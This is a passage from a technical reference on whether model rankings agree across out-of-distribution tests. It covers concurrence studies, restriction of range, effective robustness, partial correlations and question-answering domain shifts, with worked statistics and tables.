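Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, measured both concurrence and its noise limit. They studied compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, using four datasets in which a model turns sentences into formal expressions. SCAN and COGS use sentences generated by rules. In SCAN, the model turns commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in COGS it turns English sentences into logical formulas. GeoQuery (geography) and Spider (databases) use questions written by people, which the model turns into database queries.

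Each dataset comes in several splits, which divide the same kind of material into training and test parts in different ways. For instance, a length split tests on longer examples than those in training, and a template split tests on new sentence or query patterns. Four of the 18 splits are ordinary random ones. Sun and colleagues trained six approaches on every split: the pretrained models T5 and BART; a Transformer and two LSTMs (an older type of network) trained from scratch; and Neural-BTG, a system designed for compositional tasks. They used three seeds, or five for the LSTMs, and counted an output as right only if it matched the reference exactly.

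The mean tau over the 153 pairs of splits was 0.22, which means that on average about 61% of model pairs were in the same order on both splits. Rankings from the same split with different seeds had a mean tau of 0.76. So noise explains some of the gap between 0.22 and 1, but not most of it.

Because self-agreement was already below Liu and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 for high concurrence, Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7. Only ten of the 153 pairs met it. Seven were pairs of splits from the human-written datasets, and five involved a random split.

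Some of the ten pairs may have passed 0.7 by luck. Six approaches in random order would pass it about 3% of the time, or for roughly four pairs in 153, though averaging over seeds makes such chance agreement rarer. One of the ten pairs, at 0.76, is SCAN's template split and Spider's random split. On that SCAN split, T5 scores 34.3% and the other five approaches score between 0.0% and 1.1%. Their average scores fall in the same order as on Spider, but that order rests on differences of a few tenths of a point near zero, so it is weak evidence that the rankings agree.

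Seed noise was also very uneven. On the SCAN split that tests a held-out "turn left" command, four of the six approaches average between 61.1% and 70.3%, with standard deviations of 11 to 19 points across seeds, so a single run of each could rank those four in almost any order.

Sun and colleagues looked for what the splits that agree have in common:

| Pairs of splits | Mean tau |
|---|---|
| Both human-written | 0.54 |
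| Both synthetic | 0.22 |
| One of each | 0.19 |
| Same dataset, different kinds of split | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same kind of split | 0.32 |

The first three figures, weighted by number of pairs, average 0.26, which doesn't quite match the overall mean. They would match if the first two included each split's agreement with itself. Removing those self-comparisons would lower the human-written figure to about 0.48 and the synthetic one to about 0.10, and the human-written sets would still agree best.

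Splits labelled with the same type of shift did not reliably rank models similarly. All four datasets have a length split (Sun and colleagues made the one for COGS), and concurrence across the six pairs of these splits ranged from −0.09 to 0.54, with a mean of 0.16. Difficulty didn't explain the disagreement either, as the correlation between a pair's average score and its concurrence was 0.03.

Vocabulary did affect the rankings. When Sun and colleagues replaced selected words with invented strings, the pretrained models' scores fell sharply, while those of the models trained from scratch did not. Tau between the rankings on a split and on its altered version ranged from 0.23 to 0.69. The ranking of a pool that includes both kinds of model can therefore change simply because a test contains words that pretraining covered.

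These results show that tests with the same stated purpose can rank the same six approaches quite differently, by more than seed noise can explain. They don't carry over directly to the four tasks in this reference, because turning sentences into queries is a different task, each approach was retrained for each split, and few buyers today would consider an LSTM.

### One table, two answers

The choice of models to compare can matter as much as the choice of tests. In *GLUE-X*, a collection of OOD tests for eight standard language-understanding tasks, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report enough scores to check this. They fine-tuned 19 pretrained models, from ALBERT-base (12 million parameters) to GPT2-large (774 million), on each task's usual training data, then tested them on 15 datasets from other sources.

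No model had the best OOD score on every task. ELECTRA-large came first on four tasks, T5-large on three and XLNet-large on one. XLNet-large came first on natural language inference after fine-tuning on MNLI, but 16th of 19 on paraphrase detection after fine-tuning on Quora question pairs.

The figures below are this report's own calculations from scores published by Yang and colleagues. They compare how models rank on sentiment after fine-tuning on SST-2 with how they rank on NLI after fine-tuning on MNLI. Of the 171 pairs of models, 147 are in the same order in both rankings, 23 are in opposite orders, and one is tied on sentiment. Kendall's tau is therefore (147 − 23)/171, or about 0.73.

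A buyer, though, would probably look only at the leaders. These are the five best models on the NLI tests.

| Model | NLI, OOD average | Sentiment, OOD average | Sentiment rank among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet-large | 77.59 | 93.75 | 3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.28 | 93.07 | 5 |
| ELECTRA-large | 76.94 | 94.67 | 1 |
| T5-large | 76.36 | 93.83 | 2 |
| BART-large | 76.09 | 93.51 | 4 |

The columns agree on five pairs and disagree on five, so tau is 0. The high figure for the full pool comes mostly from easier comparisons. The columns agree on 68 of the 70 pairs that match one of these five models with one of the other 14, so they separate strong models from weaker ones very reliably but give almost no consistent evidence about which strong model is best.

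Each column averages several test sets, which can hide disagreements among them. The sentiment column covers IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart reviews, and the NLI column covers SNLI, SICK and the "mismatched" part of MNLI. The two columns also come from separate fine-tuning runs on different tasks, so they compare pretrained models as starting points rather than one fine-tuned model on two OOD tests. Neither 0.73 nor 0 is therefore an estimate of how well rankings transfer between text shifts.

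In the same scores, removing one model can move Pearson's r and Kendall's tau in opposite directions. Over all 19 models, r is 0.82. The original GPT-2 is last in both columns, but its sentiment score of 82.46 is far below the rest. Removing it raises r to 0.87, because GPT-2 lies well off the line through the other models. Removing it also lowers tau to 0.69, because 18 pairs of models that were in the same order in both columns are no longer counted.

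### Restriction of range

The drop from 0.73 to 0 is an effect of what statisticians call restriction of range. A correlation is high when the variation that two scores share is large relative to the scatter around it. Keeping only the top models removes most of the shared variation but leaves the scatter about as large as before. The NLI scores range over 7.9 points in the full pool but 1.5 among the best five.

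For Pearson's r there is a formula for the expected drop. Let u be the standard deviation of the selected models' scores divided by that of the full pool, on the test used to select them. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, then

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is 0.82 and u is 0.24, so the expected correlation among the five models is about 0.33, equivalent to a tau near 0.2. The observed tau of 0 is lower, but with only five models, the difference gives no reason to think that the leading models follow a different rule from the others. Choosing the five best on sentiment instead replaces RoBERTa-large with T5-base and gives a tau of 0.4, which shows how unstable tau is in such small pools.

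Perlitz and colleagues found the same pattern across more than 40 benchmarks. Agreement was lower among models of neighbouring rank than among models picked at random, and benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three. When few models were compared, tau varied with the choice of models, with a standard deviation approaching 0.25. They recommend comparing at least ten models picked at random from the whole range, and also reporting agreement within narrower groups. These are good rules for judging a benchmark, but agreement within the narrow group is what matters for choosing a model, and that group's noise limit has to be measured as well.

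Another method keeps the whole pool but counts only the close pairs. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) computes tau over pairs whose reference scores differ by no more than a set threshold. In the GLUE-X columns, a threshold of one NLI point leaves 38 pairs. The columns agree on 25, disagree on 12 and tie on one, for a tau of 0.34. Tau is 0.83 over the 133 pairs that are further apart. This method uses far more data than a comparison of five models and leads to much the same conclusion.

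However, a low tau among close competitors may matter little. A buyer who picked ELECTRA-large for its sentiment scores would get an NLI model 0.65 points below the best of the 19. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) similarly describes two very small test sets that had very different rank correlations with the full benchmark, but both reliably compared models that were at least six points apart. The study recommends reporting the smallest gap that a test orders correctly at least 80% of the time, which a buyer can compare with the gaps between shortlisted models.

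### What the pool contains

Pools also differ in what varies between their models. In a pool of different pretrained models, such as the five leaders above, pretraining text, training objective and architecture all vary at once. Each of these can help on one test and hurt on another, so this is the kind of pool where rankings can differ most between tests. Most buyers also have to choose among different pretrained models.

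Unequal preparation for the tests adds to the disagreement between rankings. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's training data. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs, and its mean rose from 0.52 to 0.76. They argue that agreement rose because fine-tuning evens out differences in how much material resembling a given test the models had seen during earlier training. Tau between MNLI and SST-2 rose only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.68.

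The pool's wide range of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, helps here too. Each model was trained on data matching each test, so these are in-distribution rankings across tasks. The result supports fine-tuning all candidates the same way before comparing them, but it doesn't show whether their rankings hold when the text then changes.

In a pool made of several sizes of one model, most of those differences disappear and the ranking mostly follows size. GLUE-X includes seven model families with two or three sizes each, which make 13 within-family pairs. The larger model scores higher in all 13 pairs on both sentiment and NLI, so tau within families is 1, compared with 0 for the top five models in the same table. But on paraphrase detection, after fine-tuning on MRPC (a small set of paired news sentences), RoBERTa-base beats RoBERTa-large by 66.89 to 65.19.

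The third kind of pool consists of checkpoints, copies of one model saved at intervals during a single fine-tuning run. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses such pools to track the NLI accuracy of OPT and OLMo2 models during training. Early checkpoints have barely learned the task and do badly on every test, so raw scores tend to rise together whatever the tests measure. The study therefore uses partial correlations, which remove the part of each OOD score that ID accuracy predicts.

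Checkpoint pools are useful for deciding when to stop training, but they provide little evidence about which pretrained model to start from. They can also make a mixed pool look larger than it is. Ten checkpoints from each of two runs make 20 candidates and 190 pairs, but 90 of those pairs compare checkpoints from the same run, and the other 100 all compare the same two runs.

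## Allowing for accuracy on familiar text

Two OOD tests can rank models alike simply because scores on both rise with ID accuracy. That agreement is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show that a model that handles contracts better than its ID accuracy predicts will also handle paraphrases better than predicted. To check that, a researcher has to subtract the score predicted by ID accuracy from each model's actual score on each OOD test, then compare the differences across the two tests.

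### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use two image classifiers to illustrate the problem. The first scores 80% on ordinary test images and 75% on shifted ones, a loss of 5 points. The second drops from 90% to 76%, a loss of 14. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust, even though it scores slightly lower on the shifted images.

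Their measure, effective robustness, compares each model with what is normal for its ID accuracy:

effective robustness = OOD score − β(ID score)

Here β(x) is the OOD score that a trend across many models predicts for a model with ID score x. A model on the trend has an effective robustness of 0, and a model two points above it has +2.

Taori and colleagues fit the trend as a straight line after converting both accuracies to logits, and then convert its predictions back:

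logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

logit(β(x)) = c + d × logit(x)

The conversion to logits stretches the scale near 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% removes half the errors and is about 17 times as large in logits as a rise from 60% to 61%, which removes one error in 40. If c = −0.4 and d = 0.8, models with ID accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% should score 67.0%, 79.5% and 87.6% on the OOD test. A straight line through the first two points in plain percentages would predict only 85.8% for the third model, so that model would appear to have 1.8 points of extra robustness when it has none.

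The choice of scale matters most when accuracies span a wide range. In the image work of Miller and colleagues, a straight line in plain percentages already had an R² of 0.98 on two pairs of test sets, and logits raised it to 1.0. (R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the prediction accounts for.)

The choice of models for the baseline also matters. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models trained without any robustness technique. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) brought the measure to text and used fully fine-tuned models. A buyer with a dozen candidates will probably have to fit the trend to the candidates themselves. Their residuals (actual scores minus predicted ones) then average about zero however robust the pool is as a whole, so they show how the candidates compare with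 each other but not whether any of them is robust by a wider standard.

### Partial correlation

With two OOD tests, each model has two residuals. The partial correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of residuals. It is positive if models that score higher than predicted on one test tend to do so on the other.

The table shows five invented models. For simplicity, the predictions come from straight lines fitted to their plain percentages by least squares.

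| Model | ID score | Contracts | Predicted | Residual | Paraphrases | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 61 | 62 | −1 | 53 | 50 | +3 |
| B | 75 | 68 | 66 | +2 | 52 | 55 | −3 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 58 | 60 | −2 |
| D | 85 | 72 | 74 | −2 | 66 | 65 | +1 |
| E | 90 | 79 | 78 | +1 | 71 | 70 | +1 |

The raw scores on contracts and paraphrases agree well, with a Pearson's r of 0.88 and a tau of 0.8 (only A and B swap places). But the residuals correlate at −0.65. B does better than expected on contracts and worse than expected on paraphrases, while A and D do the reverse.

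When both trends are straight lines, three ordinary correlations are enough to work this out. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between the two OOD scores, and r₁ and r₂ the correlation of each with the ID score:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Here r₁ is 0.970 and r₂ is 0.955, so ID accuracy alone would produce a correlation of about 0.93 between the two tests. The partial correlation is negative because the observed correlation, though high at 0.88, is below 0.93.

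Five models are far too few to establish this. If the residuals were unrelated, a partial correlation at least as far from zero as −0.65 would occur about 35% of the time.

### When to remove ID accuracy

E is the best choice for a buyer picking one of these five models because it scores highest on both kinds of text. Its ID accuracy explains those scores, but that doesn't make it a worse choice. The buyer can ignore the partial correlation, because the raw score measures how many inputs a model gets right.

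Choosing a model by effective robustness can favor one that is much less accurate under shift. Taori and colleagues tested image models with adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered images. On a test of small changes between video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 models among them scored on average 8.5 points lower on that test than the same design without adversarial training. Their ID accuracy had fallen so far that they still scored poorly, even though they did better than expected for models with that ID accuracy.

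The partial correlation matters to a buyer when candidates have the same ID score. Suppose two more models both have an ID score of 85, and score 77 and 71 on contracts. In the toy pool, each point above the contracts trend goes with one point below the paraphrase trend. The expected paraphrase scores are therefore 62 and 68, so the model that does better on contracts should score six points lower on paraphrases. Among models with equal ID scores, the raw and partial correlations are the same because there is no difference in ID score to adjust for. Close competitors on a shortlist usually have nearly equal ID scores.

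Researchers also need residuals to find out whether a technique that helps with one shift helps with another. Taori and colleagues used them to test this for image models. Effective robustness to a newly collected test set had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to blur, noise and similar corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. For these models, robustness to artificial changes therefore barely predicted robustness to new photographs.

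However, controlling for ID accuracy can remove some of the robustness a researcher wants to measure. If a model learns how negation works, its scores may rise on familiar text, contracts and paraphrases together. The regression then attributes the OOD gains to ID accuracy and doesn't count them as robustness. A partial correlation near zero therefore means that the OOD tests share almost nothing beyond what the ID test measures, though they may still depend on many of the same skills.

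### Checkpoints from one fine-tuning run

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* tracks NLI accuracy across checkpoints. It fine-tunes eight models from the OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on only 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, and repeats each setting three times. The seven OOD tests are the other of those two datasets, HANS, ANLI, PAWS, RTE (a general entailment set), SciTail (science exam questions) and WNLI (which tests what a pronoun refers to). The researchers drop all neutral examples because datasets define "neutral" differently. This leaves two labels, so guessing scores 50%.

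For each model and training set, the researchers calculate partial correlations as follows:

1. Save checkpoints during fine-tuning, and score each one on the ID test and the seven OOD tests.
2. Discard the first two checkpoints of each run, when training is still very unstable.
3. For each OOD test, fit a curve that predicts a checkpoint's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, using all three runs.
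4. Subtract the predictions from the actual scores.
5. Correlate the residuals for each of the 21 pairs of OOD tests.

Comparing checkpoints of one model holds its size and pretraining data constant. In a pool of different models, differences in size and pretraining data could raise two OOD scores by more than ID accuracy predicts, which alone could produce a positive partial correlation between those scores.

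The researchers fitted the curve with a generalised additive model (GAM). With a single predictor, a GAM is a smooth curve that can follow bends in the data. They also tried a straight line and ridge regression, which here is a straight line pulled towards the horizontal.

| Method | Mean R² | Median R² | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.332 | 0.188 | 2.20 |
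| Straight line | 0.446 | 0.391 | 1.93 |
| GAM | 0.624 | 0.646 | 1.36 |

The GAM does better on these figures, but that isn't enough reason to choose it, because a more flexible curve nearly always fits its own data better. A curve that passed through every point would have an R² of 1 and leave no residuals to correlate. Plotting the residuals against ID accuracy is a better check. In the study's plot for SmolLM 3B on RTE, the residuals from the straight line still follow a pattern as ID accuracy rises, while those from the GAM show no clear trend.

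### Three shapes

There is independent evidence that the relation between ID and OOD scores is often nonlinear. Yuan and colleagues plotted OOD scores against ID scores for their benchmark suite BOSS, varying model size, training steps, the amount of training data and the number of adjustable parameters. The plots had three main shapes, which depended largely on the task.

| Shape | Where it appears | Proposed explanation |
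|---|---|---|
| Straight rising line | Sentiment, named entity recognition and most of toxicity | What a model learns about the task carries over to other text |
| Two rising pieces, the second steeper | Question answering | Models learn shortcuts first and the task itself later |
| V: falling, then rising | Mainly NLI | Middling models get better at a shortcut such as word overlap; stronger ones learn to ignore it |

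(One toxicity test, AdvCivil, fits none of these, because its scores fall as ID accuracy rises.)

The explanations are plausible, but Yuan and colleagues proposed them after seeing the plots and did not test them separately. Part of the bend could also come from how the test sets were built. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 model had misclassified. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Something similar may happen with AdversarialQA, which consists of questions that earlier models got wrong. This wouldn't explain a bend on NewsQA, which wasn't filtered this way.

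Guessing can also flatten a curve. In the plot of MNLI against ANLI, the vertical axis runs only from 28% to 38%, and guessing gives about 33%. The V is at most a few points deep, and weak models can't fall much further.

### How a bad fit creates a correlation

Bends matter because a straight-line fit leaves part of the ID trend in the residuals for both tests. Take the extreme case in which ID accuracy completely determines both OOD scores, so there is no separate robustness to find and a correct fit would leave nothing to correlate. Suppose each score follows two straight segments that meet at the same ID accuracy. After a straight-line fit, the two sets of residuals are exact multiples of each other, so the partial correlation is 1 if both trends bend the same way and −1 if they bend in opposite directions.

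Real data are less extreme, but the choice of curve still changes the results a great deal. The December 2025 preprint of *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* says this choice has "only a minor impact", but the version published in 2026 has a passage headed "Regressor choice matters". In the published version's grids for models fine-tuned on 128 examples, 138 of the 336 partial correlations (41%) have opposite signs under the straight line and the GAM. If the signs from the two methods were unrelated, about half would differ.

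The two methods can give opposite signs even when both correlations are large. In 75 cases the correlation is at least 0.5 in size with both methods, and in 27 of those the signs are opposite. For OLMo2 32B fine-tuned on SNLI, the partial correlation between WNLI and PAWS is 0.94 with the straight line and −0.86 with the GAM. The GAM is probably the better choice where the trend is curved, but a single coefficient deserves little trust unless it is similar with both methods.

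The GAM also fits some tests much better than others. For OLMo2 32B fine-tuned on 32 SNLI examples, its R² is 0.857 on RTE but only 0.230 on MNLI, where its predictions are off by about four points on average. The low R² could mean that the curve has the wrong shape, that the scores are noisy, or that the checkpoints really differ in robustness. Only a wrongly shaped curve would be a fault in the method, and we can't tell from R² which explanation is correct.

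The researchers checked whether the curves' fit was related to the results, and found that R² correlates at 0.4 with the partial correlations, so better fits go with more positive correlations. Better curves might therefore reveal more shared robustness than the study reports. The researchers don't press this interpretation, because R² also depends on how much the OOD scores vary, which alone could produce the link. If a model never gets far above guessing on a test, its scores there are mostly noise, so the curve explains little and the residuals don't correlate with anything. On tests the model does learn, both R² and the partial correlations can be higher. The 0.4 correlation is a reason to read the published coefficients cautiously, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

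### Mixed pools and stages of training

A single curve can also fail because it covers models that follow different trends. Teney and colleagues took ten networks pretrained on medical images and retrained the last layer of each with different seeds and for different lengths of time. Within nearly every network, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. When they plotted only the longest-trained versions of all ten networks together, this pattern disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy but widely varying OOD accuracy. A regression on these pooled points would compare each network with a trend that none of them follows.

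They found a similar trade-off in text when they fine-tuned BERT-tiny to sort research abstracts into 172 subjects and tested it on abstracts from another period. Higher ID accuracy came with lower OOD accuracy across seeds and training lengths. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* avoids mixing such trends by fitting a separate curve for each model.

Within one run, several OOD scores can move together as training proceeds. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) followed image models pretrained on very large datasets. The models' effective robustness, measured against a baseline of other, fully trained models, rose early in fine-tuning and peaked. By the end it had vanished on one test set, although ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising, but some of it remained on two others.

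A regression on ID accuracy can account for such a pattern only while ID accuracy is still changing. Twenty late checkpoints with the same ID score all get the same prediction, so if two OOD scores drift upwards together across them, the drift counts as a positive partial correlation. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same model, so twenty of them provide much less information than twenty independent observations, and very large correlations can easily arise by chance.

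### Errors in the ID score

Even with the right curve, measurement error in the ID score affects both sets of residuals. If both OOD scores rise with ID accuracy, the regression predicts OOD scores that are too high for a model that was lucky on the ID test, so both of its residuals are too low. The reverse happens for an unlucky model. These shared errors create a positive partial correlation even if the true one is zero.

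For straight-line trends, we can work out its size. Let λ be the share of the variance in measured ID scores that reflects real differences, and let b₁ and b₂ be the true slopes of the two trends. The error then adds this amount to the covariance of the residuals:

b₁ × b₂ × (1 − λ) × (variance of true ID accuracy)

Suppose the true ID accuracies in a shortlist have a standard deviation of one point, and the ID test has 3,600 examples. At around 90% accuracy, the sampling error is half a point, so λ = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Suppose also that both slopes are 1.5 and each OOD score has independent scatter of one point. The added covariance is then 0.45 and each residual has a variance of 1.45, so the partial correlation is 0.31 even though robustness on one test is unrelated to robustness on the other.

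Using a larger ID test set reduces the problem. Splitting the ID test set in two and using a different half to predict each OOD score also helps, because luck on one half doesn't carry over to the other. In this example, splitting lowers the false correlation from 0.31 to 0.14, even though each half is noisier than the full test.

Noise in the OOD scores has the opposite effect, pulling partial correlations towards zero. It affects residuals much more than raw scores, because the regression has already removed most of the real variation. In the toy pool, an error of one point would make up about 3% of the variance in the raw contracts scores but half the variance in their residuals. A low partial correlation can therefore mean that robustness doesn't carry over, or only that the tests were too small to measure it. Measuring each test's agreement with itself, as is done for raw rankings, can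 show which if the residuals are used instead.

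## Question answering: where rankings carry over best between domains

Extractive question answering gives the cleanest test of whether a ranking holds across domains, because SQuADShifts changes the source of the passages and keeps almost everything else the same. Miller and colleagues, who built it, ran more than 100 models that research teams had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard since 2016, using each submission's exact weights and settings. The models range from an unsupervised system that scores 54.7 F1 on SQuAD to XLNet, which scores 95.1.

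For each new test set, they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's F1 there from its F1 on SQuAD.

| Test set | Average drop in F1 | Slope of the line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

A slope of 1.36 means that one extra point on SQuAD goes with 1.36 extra points on Amazon reviews. The gaps between strong and weak models are therefore wider on the reviews, even though the models lose a lot of accuracy there.

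The lines compare each new set with SQuAD, but together they also limit how far two new sets can disagree. An R² of 0.90 for Reddit and 0.89 for Amazon means that the two sets correlate with SQuAD at about 0.95 and 0.94. Their correlation with each other must then be at least 0.79. For the Times the minimum is 0.88 with Reddit and 0.87 with Amazon. (This assumes that all the lines cover the same models, which is nearly true.)

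Ninety-six models have published scores on both the Times and Reddit sets. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is about 0.91, which means the two sets put roughly 96% of model pairs in the same order.

### The best 25 models

Most of those 96 models are no longer serious candidates, and many of the pairs match a BERT model with a much weaker one from 2016 or 2017. The 25 models with the highest SQuAD scores, from 90.6 to 95.1, make a more realistic shortlist. Ranking them on each set gives these values of tau:

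| Pair of test sets | Best 25 on SQuAD | Without XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD and Times | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| SQuAD and Reddit | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| SQuAD and Amazon | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Times and Reddit | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Times and Amazon | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Reddit and Amazon | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Agreement between the Times and Reddit drops from 0.91 to 0.63, as we would expect from restriction of range. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably due to chance, because the 95% intervals on the Reddit scores extend about 0.7 points either way and 12 of the 25 models have Reddit scores between 80.0 and 81.9. Several of the 25 models are also closely related, such as two nearly identical entries from one team, so the pool is less varied than its size suggests.

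Even so, the model rankings on Reddit and Amazon match each other more closely than either matches the ranking on SQuAD. Someone choosing a model for product reviews would therefore have learned more from a test on Reddit posts than from the SQuAD score. With XLNet excluded, the Times ranking predicted the Reddit ranking no better than the SQuAD ranking did. One possible reason for this pattern is the kind of question each text produces. Miller and colleagues labelled 192 examples from each set by hand. About a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions needed world knowledge to connect the wording of the question to the passage, compared with a tenth or less of the Times and SQuAD questions. But they also found that differences in the type of reasoning explained almost none of the drop in scores, so this explanation of the rankings is only a guess.

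OOD tests can reveal problems that SQuAD doesn't, as they did with XLNet. The model ranks first on SQuAD but 34th on the Times, 21st on Reddit and seventh on Amazon. On the Times it loses about 10 points of F1 but 40 points of exact match, which counts only answers identical to a reference answer. This suggests that XLNet usually found the right part of the passage but marked its start or end wrongly. The drop remained when Miller and colleagues normalised the punctuation, but a variant called XLNet-123 didn't have the problem.

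Choosing a model by its Reddit score would have worked much better than choosing by its SQuAD score, although the Reddit ranking was far from perfect. If we exclude five models from the MRQA competition, which had more training data, XLNet scored highest on SQuAD but was 8.5 points below the best model on the Times, 6.4 below on Reddit and 5.5 below on Amazon. SpanBERT, a BERT variant that learns to predict whole phrases, scored highest of these models on Reddit and was 0.5 points below the best on the Times and 2.4 below on Amazon.

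Delphi, one of those five MRQA entries, was the best model on all three new domains, though it was only fourth on SQuAD. Its F1 on Reddit was 88.0, against 85.4 for SpanBERT, although their SQuAD scores differ by only 0.1. More varied fine-tuning data doesn't reliably have this effect, since many of the models with extra data stayed close to the usual line.

Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation between SQuAD scores and scores on AddSent, an older adversarial test that adds a distracting sentence to the passage. AddSent tries up to five such sentences per question and keeps the model's worst result. Its R² with SQuAD is 0.73, so the correlation between AddSent and Amazon scores could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.98. Picking one of the sentences at random, so that the choice no longer depends on the model, raises R² only to 0.79.

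### More than 350 models

Awadalla and colleagues tested whether the trend holds for a much wider range of models and test sets. They evaluated over 350 models, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, using SQuAD as the ID set. The 15 OOD sets were the four from SQuADShifts and 11 from MRQA, including trivia questions, medical articles, film plots and school exams.

The models also differ in how they learn the task. Prompt fine-tuning trains the model to write the answer as text, without the output layer that ordinary full fine-tuning adds. Other models get no training on the task. In zero-shot use, their prompt contains only the passage and question. In-context learning adds one or four solved examples before the passage and question.

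Fully fine-tuned encoder-only models such as BERT, decoder-only models such as GPT-2, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 all follow the same trend when they use the same kind of output layer. A buyer who knows a model's SQuAD score therefore gains little from also knowing its architecture when predicting its performance in other domains. However, the architectures also had different pretraining text, so the effects of architecture and pretraining text could be offsetting each other.

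Changing fewer parameters doesn't help either. Awadalla and colleagues tested two kinds of adapter (small trainable layers inside a frozen model), prefix tuning (trainable vectors in front of the input) and LoRA (small trainable matrices added to the existing weights). Models tuned with these methods all stayed close to the trend for fully fine-tuned models, even though freezing most of a model might be expected to preserve what it learned in pretraining.

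RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed to make models more robust, also gave no noticeable gain beyond what the SQuAD score predicts. They may still help on other tasks, since earlier tests of them did not cover question answering.

Model size was only weakly linked to effective robustness (the distance from the fine-tuning trend). Awadalla and colleagues checked this only within the BERT and GPT-2 families, to hold architecture and pretraining text constant. A larger model can still score higher on SQuAD and other datasets without rising above the trend.

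The exceptions are models with little or no training on SQuAD. Zero-shot and in-context models lie well above the fine-tuning trend on average. The best fully fine-tuned model on SQuAD does about as well OOD as the best in-context model, although its SQuAD score is more than 10 points higher. Few-shot models also lie above the trend when they are fine-tuned with prompts, but not when they use the added output layer.

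The advantage of GPT models shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned them on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples, repeating each setting with three random samples. SQuAD scores rose with more examples, while effective robustness fell. A model's OOD score can still rise as the model moves closer to the trend, as long as its SQuAD score rises faster, so the drop in effective robustness is not by itself a reason for a buyer to stop at 16 examples.

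### What a common trend implies for 15 rankings

If, for each of the 15 sets, every fully fine-tuned model's score lay exactly on a trend that rose with its SQuAD score, all 15 rankings would match the SQuAD ranking, even if the trends were curved or had different slopes.

Real models scatter around the trend, so the slope affects how often the model that leads on SQuAD also leads OOD. Suppose two models are two points apart on SQuAD, and each OOD score varies independently around the trend with a standard deviation of one point. With a slope of 1.2, the expected OOD gap is 2.4 points and the model that leads on SQuAD stays ahead about 96% of the time. With a slope of 0.3, the expected gap is 0.6 points and that model stays ahead only 66% of the time.

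Three of the sets that Awadalla and colleagues discuss show why this matters:

| OOD set | Departure from the usual pattern | Likely effect on a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | All models lie close to the diagonal, where OOD and SQuAD scores are equal | Nearly repeats the SQuAD ranking |
| SearchQA | A flatter line for models fine-tuned on SQuAD | Small gaps, so more of the order comes from scatter |
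| DROP, which needs counting and arithmetic | A bend at about 70 F1 on SQuAD, with fast gains above it | Separates good models well and weak ones poorly |

As a second test, the new Wikipedia set can therefore confirm that none of the models has overfitted to the original test questions, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from it about how they handle other text. Fully fine-tuned models differ more on DROP than on SQuAD, but weak models differ little on it, so a team comparing models tuned on a handful of examples might see mostly noise.

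SearchQA can also reverse the order of models in a pool that mixes prompted and fine-tuned ones. On most test sets, a prompted model can beat a fine-tuned model that has a higher SQuAD score. On SearchQA, only GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT-175B keep this advantage among the prompted models. A smaller prompted model could therefore beat a fine-tuned model on newspaper questions and lose to it on SearchQA. The common trend supports carrying rankings over between fully fine-tuned models, but much less so between models that learned the task in different ways.

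A bigger limitation is that the study's main results plot SQuAD scores against the mean of the 15 OOD scores, and averaging removes most of the scatter that makes rankings differ. If each set had an independent scatter of three points, the mean of 15 would have a scatter of only 3/√15, or about 0.8 points. A model could score five points above the trend on film plots and five below on medical articles, and the two differences would cancel out in the mean.

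Awadalla and colleagues also plot each set separately, and most of those plots show a similar trend. But they don't report how well the rankings on two OOD sets agree, or whether models above the trend on one set are above it on others. Average effective robustness can be low whether all 15 rankings agree closely or the top few models rank quite differently from set to set. Similarly, six fine-tuning runs of RoBERTa-large with different random seeds had almost the same average effective robustness, but the runs could still have ranked differently on individual sets.

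### Newer models

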